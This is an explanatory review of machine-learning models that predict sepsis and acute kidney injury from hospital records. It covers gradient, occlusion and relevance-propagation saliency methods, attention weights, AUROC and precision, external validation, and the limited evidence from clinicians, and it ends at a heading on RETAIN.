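# Explaining AI predictions of sepsis and acute kidney injury from hospital records: saliency, attention and what clinicians make of them

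## Sepsis, kidney injury and the case for explaining predictions

Hospitals keep electronic records of patients' vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. Researchers and software companies have built machine-learning models that use these records to estimate the probability that a patient will develop sepsis, lose kidney function or die within the next hours or days. Many of the models come with an explanation, usually a ranking or a coloured chart of the measurements that contributed most to the prediction. Developers add explanations because nobody can understand the larger models by inspecting them, and because doctors and nurses have to decide whether to act on a probability they cannot check. Whether an explanation helps them depends partly on the model and partly on the people who use it.

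### Two conditions in which hours count

The Sepsis-3 definition, which an international task force published in 2016, describes sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction that results from the body's disordered response to an infection. No single test detects sepsis, so researchers use a rule to identify it in hospital records. According to *Sepsis-3 criteria in AmsterdamUMCdb*, the rule requires a suspected or documented infection and an acute rise of at least two points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. SOFA grades six organ systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each. The task force compared several scores on the records of 1.3 million hospital encounters around Pittsburgh. *Raising concerns about the Sepsis-3 definitions* reports that the task force chose SOFA because it predicted death in intensive care as well as a more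 complicated score did.

A suspicion of infection is harder to find in a record than a change in a score, so studies infer it from what the staff did. Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, required both a body-fluid sample for culture and a course of antibiotics. The antibiotic had to follow within 72 hours if the culture came first, and the culture had to follow within 24 hours if the antibiotic came first. They looked for the SOFA rise between 48 hours before the suspicion and 24 hours after it. This rule does not count a patient as having sepsis if nobody suspected an infection, however ill the patient was. The label also draws on some of the same measurements that the model takes as input, and this circularity matters when judging plausible-looking explanations. Studies also differ in how they define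 suspicion and compute SOFA, as *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) points out, so two models of "sepsis" may be predicting somewhat different events.

Treatment is mainly antibiotics, fluids and support for failing organs, and its timing matters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* links each hour's delay to 4% higher mortality, though this is an association and sicker patients may differ in other ways.

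Acute kidney injury (AKI) is a sudden loss of kidney function. The usual rules come from KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes), an international guideline body, and lean on creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Under the 2012 criteria, which *Predictive model for acute kidney injury in critical patients with pulmonary embolism* sets out in full, a patient has AKI on meeting any one of these conditions:

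- creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dl (26.5 µmol/l) within 48 hours;
- creatinine reaches at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline within seven days;
- urine output stays below 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight per hour for at least six hours.

Many records lack reliable urine measurements. Lauritsen and colleagues had none and used only the two creatinine rules, taking the patient's average creatinine over the previous year as the baseline. KDIGO's *acute kidney injury* page presents a 2026 draft revision, the first major update since 2012, that adds biomarkers of structural damage to the functional criteria.

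Predictions of AKI are wanted for the same reason as such biomarkers. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* that creatinine and urine output often reveal AKI only after the injury, when the best time to intervene has passed. They report that AKI affects 10–15% of hospital patients and up to half of those in intensive care. A warning some hours earlier would let staff stop drugs that harm the kidney, or correct blood pressure and fluids. An AKI model therefore has to give a warning sooner than a slow blood test, while a sepsis model has to detect signs that clinicians have not yet noticed.

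### The record as a table

Researchers have to put a patient's record into a regular format before a model can use it. Lauritsen and colleagues, working from 163,050 Danish hospital admissions, divided the 24 hours before each prediction into hourly steps and kept 33 variables (six vital signs and 27 laboratory values). If a variable was measured more than once in an hour, they used the average. The result is an electronic health record (EHR) time series of 24 rows and 33 columns, or 792 cells.

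Most of the cells are empty. An admission in these data had 39 laboratory measurements on average, while a single 24-hour window has 648 laboratory cells. Even if all 39 measurements fell on the same day, they would fill 6% of them. Here is a corner of such a table for an invented patient, with hour 24 the most recent:

| Hour | Pulse | Breaths per min | Systolic pressure | Temp. (°C) | Lactate | Creatinine | C-reactive protein |
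|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 88 | 18 | 126 | 37.6 | – | 84 | 62 |
| 20 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 21 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 22 | 97 | 22 | 114 | 38.3 | – | – | – |
| 23 | 104 | 24 | 108 | – | 2.6 | – | – |
| 24 | 110 | 26 | 101 | 38.7 | – | – | – |

Nobody measured anything in hours 20 and 21, presumably because the patient seemed well, and by hour 23 someone was worried enough to order a lactate test. Statisticians call this informative missingness, because the gaps are related to the patient's condition. A model can learn from the fact that a clinician ordered the test, so an explanation that highlights "lactate" doesn't show whether the prediction depended on the result or on the order.

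Many models also cannot handle missing values. Of the 47 AKI studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed, 13 filled gaps with a mean or median, six carried the last value forward, 15 used more elaborate methods and six did not report their method. A filled-in value can then appear in an explanation as though someone had measured it.

Most of the models are either large ensembles of decision trees, built with programs such as XGBoost, or neural networks. The tree ensembles typically use a summary of the table (latest value, average, trend), while neural networks can use the hourly sequence directly.

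### How often an alert is right

A risk model outputs a probability, which triggers an alert if it exceeds a threshold chosen by the hospital. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who don't. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

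AUROC does not account for how rare the condition is, but a nurse who receives an alert wants to know what share of alerts are correct, which is called the positive predictive value, or precision.

Precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the Danish data, 2.44% of admissions involved sepsis. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, run on 10,000 such admissions, would flag 195 of the 244 with sepsis and 976 of the 9,756 without it. About one in six of its 1,171 alerts would be correct. AKI was rarer in these data, at 0.75% of admissions, and with the same sensitivity and specificity, under 6% of alerts would be correct.

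Unlike AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) reflects how rare the condition is. It summarises precision against sensitivity (also called recall) over all thresholds. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUPRC of roughly the prevalence, here 0.024, and an AUROC of 0.5. The two measures can differ greatly for the same model. For sepsis, Lauritsen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.92 at onset and 0.80 a full day earlier, which looks like a modest decline, but AUPRC dropped from 0.43 to 0.08. Neither measure shows whether the model is calibrated, meaning whether sepsis follows in about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk.

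More than half of US hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic records, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. An outside validation of the first version, covering 38,455 hospitalisations, found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed two in three cases (a sensitivity of 33%), and seven of every eight alerts were false (a precision of 12%). *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites these figures as a warning against relying on developers' results. That version was a penalised regression with fixed coefficients, which is simple by current standards, so complexity did not cause its poor performance. Epic has since moved to gradient-boosted trees trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested this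 second version on 227,091 inpatient encounters in four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. This was a clear improvement, but precision was still low and the model still produced a heavy load of alerts.

### Many models, few field tests

Results in the research literature are better. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) pooled 34 studies of models that predict the onset of sepsis and found an average AUROC of 0.913. Some of them work at AITRICS, a Korean company, but they also report a wide 95% prediction interval, from 0.660 to 0.983. A comparable model's true AUROC in a new hospital would probably fall within this range, which spans mediocre to excellent performance.

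Shi and colleagues found that the AUROC of models predicting AKI in intensive care often dropped by 0.05 to 0.1 when researchers tested them on patients from elsewhere. A third review, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026), covers models that predict death and other outcomes in intensive-care patients who already have sepsis. Of its 75 studies, 69 used MIMIC, a family of public databases from a single Boston hospital.

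| Review | What the models predict | Studies | Prospective | Externally validated | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Onset of sepsis | 34 | 3 or 4 | 5 (some only multicentre) | No count |
| Shi and colleagues | AKI in intensive care | 47 | 2 | 14 | 33 |
| Mazza and colleagues | Death and other outcomes in sepsis | 75 | 3 | 27 | 64 |

About 70% of the AKI studies and 85% of the sepsis-outcome studies supply an explanation, but surprisingly, only a handful in either group followed patients forward in time (last column). (Lee and colleagues count three prospective studies in their text but mark four in their list.) Most published explanations therefore come from models that have probably never been used at a bedside, and these studies can't show what a clinician would have done with the explanations.

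Evidence that alerts save lives is even weaker. The best-known result concerns the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert used at five US hospitals. In-hospital mortality was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert was not confirmed in that time. But teams may well respond faster to people who are more obviously infected, or on better-staffed shifts, so *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates the study at serious risk of bias.

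Raszke, Giebel and colleagues, in *Patient Benefits in the Context of Sepsis-Related AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, call real-world use of such systems negligible, with most still prototypes at one hospital or one hospital operator. This seems at odds with Epic's wide reach. Probably, researchers have published many models but vendors have released very few, and one of those few came from Epic, which already supplied the hospitals' record systems.

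### Local and global explanations

A local explanation covers one prediction for one patient, for example that a man's predicted risk of sepsis is 40% mainly because his breathing has quickened over the past four hours. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many patients, for example that creatinine counts most towards predictions of AKI across the whole hospital. Averaging local scores over many patients gives a global ranking, but an individual patient's scores can't be recovered from the average. A low platelet count might decide the prediction for a few patients and still rank twentieth overall.

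Mazza and colleagues found that the explanations in the studies they reviewed were usually global rankings, and few studies connected them to a treatment decision or anything clinicians did. A global ranking can help a developer look for faults or a hospital committee decide whether to install the model, but it gives a nurse responding to an alert very little information about that patient.

### The argument in five premises

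The case for explanations turns up in the opening paragraphs of a large share of papers in this field. Lauritsen and colleagues call transparency and explainability "an absolute necessity" for the widespread use of AI in clinics: clinicians must understand a model's reasoning so that they can trust its predictions and identify the cases it gets wrong. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, add that clinicians can often tell when a model has latched on to noise or to the wrong variables, and that they have to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. (There is a legal argument too, from European data-protection law, but Mesinovic and colleagues report disagreement over whether that law grants a right to an explanation at all.)

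Laid out step by step, the argument needs five premises:

1. The explanation reports what actually drove the prediction. Researchers call this faithfulness.
2. Clinicians can check the explanation against medical knowledge. An explanation that agrees with what they already believe is plausible; one that does not should put them on guard.
3. The explanation makes clinicians accept the system, as shown by what they say about it or by whether they keep using it.
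4. The explanation changes what they do: they take a culture, start an antibiotic or stop a drug that they otherwise would not have. This is influence.
5. It changes what they do for the better, above all when the AI is wrong.

Each of these premises can hold while others fail. Doctors may like a chart that misrepresents the model, or praise an explanation and then treat the patient exactly as they would have without it. The fifth premise matters most to patients because so many alerts are false. If five in six are wrong, staff need help identifying the one that is right. The fifth premise is also in tension with the third, because an explanation that makes people more willing to accept a system may also make them more willing to accept its mistakes. That would increase automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without looking for evidence against it.

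The next three sections describe how researchers compute explanations, and the sections after those test the premises in turn.

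## Saliency: tracing a risk score back to hourly measurements

A saliency method scores how much each input contributed to a single prediction. For a hospital record, every cell in the table gets a score, which makes 792 scores for a record in the Danish format. Developers usually show the scores as colours or dot sizes on top of the measurements, hence the name "saliency map".

Saliency maps come from image recognition, where they show which pixels led a network to label a photograph as a dog. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) found that researchers had adapted most methods for time series from work on images and text. Anyone can see whether a map has highlighted the dog, but even specialists may struggle to interpret the highlighted part of some physiological signals, which makes a faulty map harder to notice.

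In the formulas below, x is the patient's whole table, x(t,i) is the value of variable i at hour t, f(x) is the model's output and R(t,i) is the saliency score of that cell. The output can be the probability or the logit, the unbounded number that a network converts into a probability in its last step. Researchers calculate R from gradients, by occlusion or by relevance propagation, and these methods can produce different scores for the same patient and model.

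### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to one cell:

R(t,i) = ∂f(x) / ∂x(t,i)

The slope for a measurement shows how much the risk score would change if that one value were slightly higher. A computer gets all 792 slopes from one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that developers use in training. But a slope measures only the score's sensitivity to a measurement, not how much the measurement contributed to the score, which is what a doctor wants to know when asking why a patient's score is high.

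How much a measurement contributes to the score can differ completely from how much the score would change if the measurement changed slightly. In an invented model, lactate adds nothing to the score up to 1 mmol/l, 0.1 for every further mmol/l up to 4, and nothing more after that. Lactate therefore contributes 0.3 to the score of a patient whose level is 6. The slope at 6 is zero, because a slightly higher lactate would not change the score, so a gradient map would leave the cell blank.

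A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies the slope by the value:

R(t,i) = x(t,i) × ∂f(x) / ∂x(t,i)

This score equals what the cell adds to the output only in a linear model, where the slope is the variable's weight. In a curved model, the lactate of 6 still scores 0 because the slope there is 0 (6 × 0 = 0). The scores also depend on where each variable's zero is set. Developers often rescale each variable so that its average is 0, which gives an average lactate a score of 0 even if it greatly lowers the predicted risk of sepsis.

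Integrated gradients deal with the flat stretch. The method averages the slopes along a straight path from a baseline b to the patient's actual values:

R(t,i) = [x(t,i) − b(t,i)] × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x(t,i) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. If the baseline lactate is 1 mmol/l and the patient's is 6, the path covers 5 mmol/l. The slope is 0.1 for the first three-fifths of the path and 0 for the rest, so it averages 0.06, and 5 × 0.06 gives the full 0.3. The scores for all cells add up to f(x) − f(b), so a reader can treat each one as a share of the difference between this patient's risk score and the baseline's.

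The difficulty is choosing the baseline, which has to stand for the absence of information. For a photograph, a black image does well enough. There is no obvious equivalent for a patient: nobody has a creatinine of zero, and a normal creatinine is itself informative. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a deep interpretable network*, used a version known as expected gradients for their AKI model, DeepAKI. It draws k real patients as baselines b₁ to bₖ, picks a random α between 0 and 1 for each, and averages:

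R(i) = (1/k) × Σⱼ [x(i) − bⱼ(i)] × ∂f(bⱼ + αⱼ(x − bⱼ)) / ∂x(i)

The team took the baseline patients from the data used to develop the model, all from intensive care in Boston. A score therefore measures how much a patient's creatinine raised the predicted risk compared with those patients. A value that would worry a doctor on an ordinary ward may get a low score because it is common in intensive care.

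### Occlusion

Occlusion hides a cell and runs the model again:

R(t,i) = f(x) − f(x with x(t,i) replaced by a reference value)

For the lactate of 6, with a reference value of 1, the score is again 0.3. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it works for tree ensembles as well as neural networks.

Occlusion has trouble with measurements that duplicate each other. Suppose a patient's pulse was 97, 104 and 110 in the last three hours. If occlusion hides only the 110, the model still has the 104, and the risk may hardly change. The same happens with each of the other readings, so pulse looks unimportant although the model relies on it. Hiding the whole pulse row helps, but then a fast breathing rate may make up for the missing pulse. Testing combinations soon takes too much computation, since 792 cells form 313,236 pairs. Shapley values, covered later, are a principled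 way of averaging over combinations. Lauritsen and colleagues give the amount of computation as a reason to prefer methods that work backwards through the network, because those need a fixed number of passes however many variables there are.

Occlusion also can't separate a lactate result from the order for the test, because hiding the cell may remove both.

The best-known AKI model with an occlusion analysis is Google DeepMind's, from 2019. The team trained a recurrent network, which reads a record in time order and retains information from earlier entries, on the records of 703,782 adults from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. With two false alerts for every true one, it predicted 55.8% of inpatient AKI episodes up to 48 hours ahead, and 90.2% of those in which the patient went on to need dialysis. The team used occlusion to study how much individual clinical features mattered to the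 trained models, and each prediction came with a list of its most salient features. Tomašev, Baur and colleagues later published the workflow as a protocol for other groups in *Use of deep learning to develop continuous-risk models for adverse event prediction* (2021). Yang and colleagues point out that nobody had independently tested the model on patients from elsewhere, so it was unclear whether its predictions would carry over to other hospitals. For the same reason, its lists of features may not carry over either.

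### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up a neural network's output layer by layer, working backward to the input cells. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer (activations, a) by weights (w) and adds up the products. In many networks, the neuron then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU.

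LRP assigns each neuron a share of the output, its relevance, and then splits this among the neurons that fed it. The basic rule, LRP-0, splits it in proportion to what each one contributed:

R(i←j) = [a(i) × w(i,j)] ÷ [sum of a × w over all neurons feeding j] × R(j)

R(i←j) is the relevance that neuron i receives from neuron j in the next layer. If i feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from all of them. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores of the input cells add up to the output that the method started with.

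Two other rules change the shares. The z-plus rule sets every negative weight to zero before it calculates them. The w-squared rule ignores the activations and uses only the squared weights:

R(i←j) = w(i,j)² ÷ [sum of w² over all neurons feeding j] × R(j)

Here is one step by hand. A neuron has a relevance of 4 and receives input from neurons A, B and C:

| Feeding neuron | Activation | Weight | Product | LRP-0 | z-plus | w-squared |
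|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 2.67 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Total | | | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With LRP-0, A and B each get 2/3 of 4. C lowered the sum, so it gets a negative score, −1/3 of 4. With z-plus, the positive products add up to 4, so A and B get 2 each and C gets nothing. The z-plus rule therefore hides evidence against the diagnosis. If C carried the information that the patient's lactate was normal, a doctor would see the same blank as if the model had ignored lactate, even though the normal lactate had counted against the diagnosis. The w-squared rule is odder still, because it gives C a positive score even though C lowered the sum.

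Lauritsen and colleagues note that gradient times input, integrated gradients and the relevance propagation rule LRP-0 all give the same scores if the network uses only ReLU activations, adds no constants to its sums and has zero as its baseline. Halving all the inputs to such a network halves the output, so the slopes are the same all along the straight line from zero to the patient's values, and averaging them, as integrated gradients does, changes nothing. Their own network met these conditions, so LRP-0 would have given them the same map as gradient times input, which is far simpler to compute. They instead chose the z-plus rule for the inner layers, because it produces sparser explanations in which a feature is either relevant or irrelevant, and the w-squared rule for the last step back to the inputs.

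The squared weights in that last step are the same for every patient, so each neuron in the first layer always divides its relevance between pulse, lactate and the other inputs in the same proportions, whether the lactate was 1 or 6 and whether or not anyone measured it. Two patients' maps differ only because different neurons in that layer were active. The article doesn't discuss this consequence.

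### From the network to the doctor's screen

Lauritsen and colleagues' explainable AI early warning score (xAI-EWS) uses a temporal convolutional network, in which small filters slide along the time axis and combine the values from several hours into one number. The filters are causal, meaning that the result for a given hour depends only on that hour and earlier ones. They are also dilated, meaning that filters in the later layers skip hours, so a few layers can cover a long period. With filters four steps wide in three blocks of layers, the network covers 1 + 3×2 + 3×3 + 3×5 = 31 hours, more than the 24-hour window it receives. The network then averages the results over time and converts them into a probability of sepsis, AKI or acute lung injury.

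The team used its 163,050 Danish admissions for five rounds of training and testing, with a different tenth of the data as the test set each time. They trained separate models for predictions 0, 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours before onset. These are the average results at the two ends of that range:

| Condition | Share of admissions | AUROC at onset | AUROC 24 h before | AUPRC at onset | AUPRC 24 h before |
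|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2.44% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| AKI | 0.75% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Acute lung injury | 1.68% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A day before onset, the AKI model's AUPRC was only 0.13, but that is about 17 times what a random ranking would score. The sepsis model's 0.08 was only about three times its own random baseline. The lung injury model's performance held steady, but the team had no measurements of oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen supplied. They defined the condition as the first use of a breathing mask that delivers air under pressure, so this model partly predicts a decision by the staff. All of these figures come from aligning patients by the hour of onset, which nobody on a ward knows in advance.

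The patient display shows the ten variables with the highest average relevance, each as a row of dots across the 24 hours. Larger dots mean higher relevance, and colour shows the measured value, from blue for the lowest 5% of values in the whole dataset, through purple around the median, to red for the highest 5%. In the published example, a patient has a 76.2% risk of sepsis, and the top three variables are fast breathing, a fast pulse and low albumin (a blood protein). The dots for breathing and pulse get bigger towards the end of the window even though the values don't rise, so the model seems to give recent readings more weight.

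The display is easy to read, but the colours need careful interpretation because they compare patients with other hospital patients, many of whom are ill. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, is normally below about 10 mg/l, but its 95th percentile in these data was around 200, so a very abnormal reading of 150 would not appear fully red. The display also works only for patients with a high predicted risk. When the predicted risk is low, there is little relevance to distribute and all the dots shrink, so a doctor who suspects sepsis can't use the display to find out why the model rated the patient as safe.

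### One patient's scores and everyone's

The population display of the xAI-EWS is a bar chart that ranks variables by their average relevance over many patients. Next to each bar, a second chart plots each data point, coloured by value and spread out by relevance. It shows, for example, that the AKI model links AKI with high creatinine and with a low estimated filtration rate, which laboratories calculate from creatinine. Lauritsen and colleagues suggest that the display can give clinicians an idea of what to expect from the model.

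Using the ranking this way has two problems. The AKI label depends on creatinine, so the top of the ranking partly repeats the definition. The ranking also includes only patients who had the condition, so it can't show which measurements set off the many false alerts. Ward staff would probably want to know that most before installing the system.

*DeepAISE* (Shashikumar, Josef and colleagues, 2019) examined how well a general ranking of features can substitute for an explanation of an individual prediction. Its sepsis model combines a recurrent network with a survival model, which estimates the time until an event. Starting four hours after admission to intensive care, it uses 65 features to estimate, every hour, the probability of sepsis within the next 2 to 12 hours. The data came from 25,820 patients at two Emory University hospitals in Atlanta, of whom 1,445 developed sepsis.

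Four hours ahead, the model reached an AUROC of 0.90 at Emory and 0.87 on the public MIMIC-III data from Boston. The article describes the Boston result as external validation, but the team trained a separate model on each dataset. The Boston result therefore shows that the training method works at a second hospital, but we can't tell from it whether a model trained in Atlanta would work there.

Each hour, DeepAISE calculates gradient times input for every feature and lists the top factors. For one patient who developed pneumonia, the list included blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity, and a consciousness score. The general ranking instead counts how often each feature stood out across patients in the ten hours before sepsis. Its top features included recent surgery, time already spent in intensive care, heart rate, temperature and white blood cell count.

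Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the difference to interactions between features. A high white cell count means less in the hours after an operation, when doctors expect one, and a low temperature is more worrying in an old patient than in a young one. The network can learn such interactions, so a feature's importance changes with the patient and the hour. To check this, the team hid ten features at a time. Hiding the ten that scored highest for the individual prediction lowered the AUROC significantly more than hiding the top ten in the general ranking, while hiding ten at random left it at 0.899. If a hospital displayed the general ranking next to each alert from a model like this one, it would often point nurses to the wrong measurements.

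The team also tested whether the model was merely repeating the SOFA part of the sepsis label. A network that received only the change in SOFA had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance. Adding fixed details such as age and weight raised this to 0.68. So a rising SOFA score explains little of the model's performance when it predicts sepsis four hours ahead. The model may still be repeating the other half of the label, the suspicion of infection, because staff who suspect an infection also order more tests.

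### Using a map to find a fault

DeepAKI is the clearest case of developers learning something useful about their model from saliency scores. Yang and colleagues trained it on patients from the Boston hospital to predict, every six hours, whether AKI would begin within the next 24 hours. They expanded 44 variables into 152 features, including recent changes, daily maximums and minimums, and 34 flags that record whether someone measured a vital sign or laboratory value that hour. The network is similar to the one in the xAI-EWS and also uses dilated causal filters.

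They then ran it on patients from a database of many US hospitals (eICU) and on patients from Zhongda Hospital in Nanjing, China:

| Test patients | Number | With AKI | AUROC | Precision at 75% sensitivity | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (same hospital as training) | 3,175 | 37.1% | 0.799 | 40.4% | 1.5 |
| Other US hospitals | 3,025 | 34.8% | 0.763 | 30.1% | 2.3 |
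| Nanjing | 2,625 | 48.7% | 0.676 | 14.6% | 5.8 |

In Nanjing, 92% of the patients who never developed AKI would have set off at least one false alert, partly because they stayed longer than patients in Boston. The model made about 20 predictions per patient in Nanjing and about six in Boston, so there were more chances for a false alert.

The saliency scores helped explain the drop. The most important features overall included urine output per kilogram of body weight, total urine output, body weight, the change in creatinine and a flag for whether urine output had been recorded that hour. The model had learned to use the flag in Boston, where staff recorded urine output in some hours and not others. Staff in Nanjing recorded it almost every hour, so the flag hardly varied there and was of little use for prediction.

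When the team removed all 34 flags and retrained the model, its AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.692 in Nanjing but fell from 0.799 to 0.787 in Boston and from 0.763 to 0.748 in the other US hospitals. The map had therefore revealed a real but small fault. Most of the gap between Boston and Nanjing remained, and Yang and colleagues attributed it to differences in patients, record systems and how often staff take measurements.

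In the DeepAISE article, Shashikumar and colleagues propose that hospitals could use the top factors to decide which laboratory tests to repeat, so that the model always has fresh values. But if a model has learned from the fact that a worried doctor ordered a test, ordering it by protocol would remove that signal, much as hourly urine records did in Nanjing.

DeepAKI plots each patient's ten leading features over 24 hours, with each value printed above its saliency score. The published example is a 71-year-old man with diabetes and chronic kidney disease. One day before his AKI began, the model put his risk at 71.6%. His creatinine had risen from 3.1 to 3.3 mg/dl, his blood urea nitrogen (another waste product) had risen by 4 mg/dl and his urine output was falling. Unlike the xAI-EWS, the display also shows negative scores for features that lowered the predicted risk.

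Some of the features the saliency map highlights follow from the definition of AKI. The top-ranked feature, urine output per kilogram per hour averaged over 12 hours, is close to the KDIGO urine criterion. The definition may also explain part of the link the model found between excess weight and AKI. A heavier patient has to produce more urine to stay above the threshold, so weight would help predict AKI even if it had no effect on the kidneys. The map does not distinguish this kind of risk factor from a biological one.

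DeepAKI needs a saliency method because of its complexity, whereas anyone can inspect the weights of a logistic regression. DeepAKI's AUROC was 0.799 in Boston, against 0.759 for logistic regression, and 0.676 in Nanjing, against 0.660. An advantage of 0.016 is weak justification for using a model that needs a second method to explain it, at least for a hospital in Nanjing's position.

### Tests with doctors and nurses

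Of these four systems, only DeepAISE had anything resembling a user test, and it was very small. Its interface shows each patient as a card with the current risk score and the change over the last hour. Clicking a card turns it over to show the top factors. Nurses can drag a card into a column for snoozed alarms or one for patients whose treatment has begun. The developers designed the interface with nurses at Emory's tele-ICU, where staff monitor intensive-care patients remotely.

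All five tele-ICU nurses who gave their opinion said that usability had improved after the team added the top factors and the workflow features. The team added both at once, so it's unclear which the nurses valued. Five out of five is also weak evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 100%. Nobody measured whether the nurses understood the factors correctly or made different decisions because of them.

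Doctors trained in emergency medicine inspected the xAI-EWS's explanations by hand. The article does not report how many doctors took part or how many explanations they found wrong, and it gives no rating scale. Emergency doctors had also chosen the 33 variables, partly to make the explanations easier to discuss, and the developers reviewed interim results with clinicians to make sure that the models had learned at least some accepted medical relationships. Explanations produced this way will tend to look sensible to emergency doctors. Lauritsen and colleagues state that the population display builds trust, but they have not shown this. They left it to later work to compare how well their display and the alternatives inform clinical experts, and they suggested a questionnaire designed for rating AI explanations.

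Yang and colleagues report no test with users. They say prospective studies still have to establish how integrated gradients could provide "truly helpful information" to clinicians. DeepMind's 2019 study used only past records and did not test its feature lists with clinicians either. Leaving explanations untested was common at the time. Di Martino and Delmastro found several studies that applied explanation methods to health data without assessing the explanations. They listed these in a separate table so that the rest of their survey could focus on studies that had assessed them.

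### Work since 2025

More recent work on AKI has focused on whether predictions stay reliable in use. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) tests models from several centres' data under simulated continuous monitoring, because it considers the usual evaluations a poor match for how hospitals would run them. Many models had an AUROC above 0.90 where they were built, but few had undergone thorough external validation or a proper calibration check. Continuous monitoring matters for saliency too, because it produces a new map with every prediction, while most published examples show a single well-chosen moment.

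Some models forecast blood test results in addition to giving a risk score. DeepMind's model did this for several tests. *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), which used records from two Korean hospitals, pairs a model that predicts AKI within seven days with one that predicts creatinine over the next 72 hours. *Multivariable Serum Creatinine Forecasting for Acute Kidney Injury Detection* (Gille et al., 2025) also predicts creatinine levels and adds an explanation. A forecast doesn't explain the risk score, but a doctor can compare it with the next blood test, whereas nothing that happens later in a patient's care shows whether a saliency score was right.

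Gille et al. also describe why a variable's importance is hard to determine from records with irregular gaps. Importance differs from one reading to the next, and the decisive reading may be an old one. For example, a creatinine result from two days ago could matter more to a prediction than forty later pulse readings. The xAI-EWS could not highlight that result because it falls outside the model's 24-hour window.

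## Attention weights and the dispute over whether they explain

Developers apply gradients, occlusion and relevance propagation to a network after training it. The network itself computes attention weights each time it makes a prediction, so displaying them takes almost no extra calculation. Because the network uses these weights, many developers have presented them as the reasons for its predictions. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 over whether that is justified.

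Attention comes from machine translation. Kaji, Zech and colleagues note in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events* (2019) that developers added it there mainly to improve performance, with interpretability as a secondary benefit.

### Scores, softmax and a weighted sum

After each hour t of a patient's record, a recurrent network holds a list of numbers, its state h(t), which summarises what it has read so far. A simple recurrent network predicts from the last state alone. A network with attention draws on all of them, in three steps:

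1. It gives each state a score e(t). One common score is the dot product of h(t) with another list of numbers, the query: multiply the two lists position by position and add up the results.
2. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, α(t) = exp(e(t)) ÷ Σₛ exp(e(s)).
3. It adds up the states in proportion to their weights, c = Σₜ α(t) × h(t), and the output layer converts c into a probability.

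For a record of only two hours with scores of 2.2 and 0, the exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the weights are about 0.9 and 0.1. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so an hour can gain weight only if another loses it. They are also always positive, so a weight can't mark an hour as evidence against the diagnosis.

A weight also isn't the same as a contribution. Suppose that each state is a single number:

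| Hour | Weight | Value | Contribution (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

A display of the weights would point firmly to hour 1, but hour 2 supplies 77% of the total.

Attention weights are also hard to interpret because the network's state at each hour includes information from earlier hours. If a patient had a high lactate at hour 6, the network can carry that information forward to hour 10 and put most of its weight on hour 10. A doctor who looks up hour 10 in the record might find only a normal temperature.

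Attention over time steps gives each hour one weight for everything staff measured in that hour, so it can pick out three in the morning but not the lactate result from that hour. Attention over variables gives each variable its own weight, and the comparisons a reader can make depend on which weights add up to 1. If the weights for each variable add up to 1 over the hours, the display can show when lactate received most weight, but the total can't be used to compare variables because it is the same even for a useless one. If the weights add up to 1 across the variables at each hour, a reader can compare lactate with pulse, but the total can't be used to tell a crisis from an uneventful hour because it is the same for both.

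### RETAIN: two sets of weights and a formula

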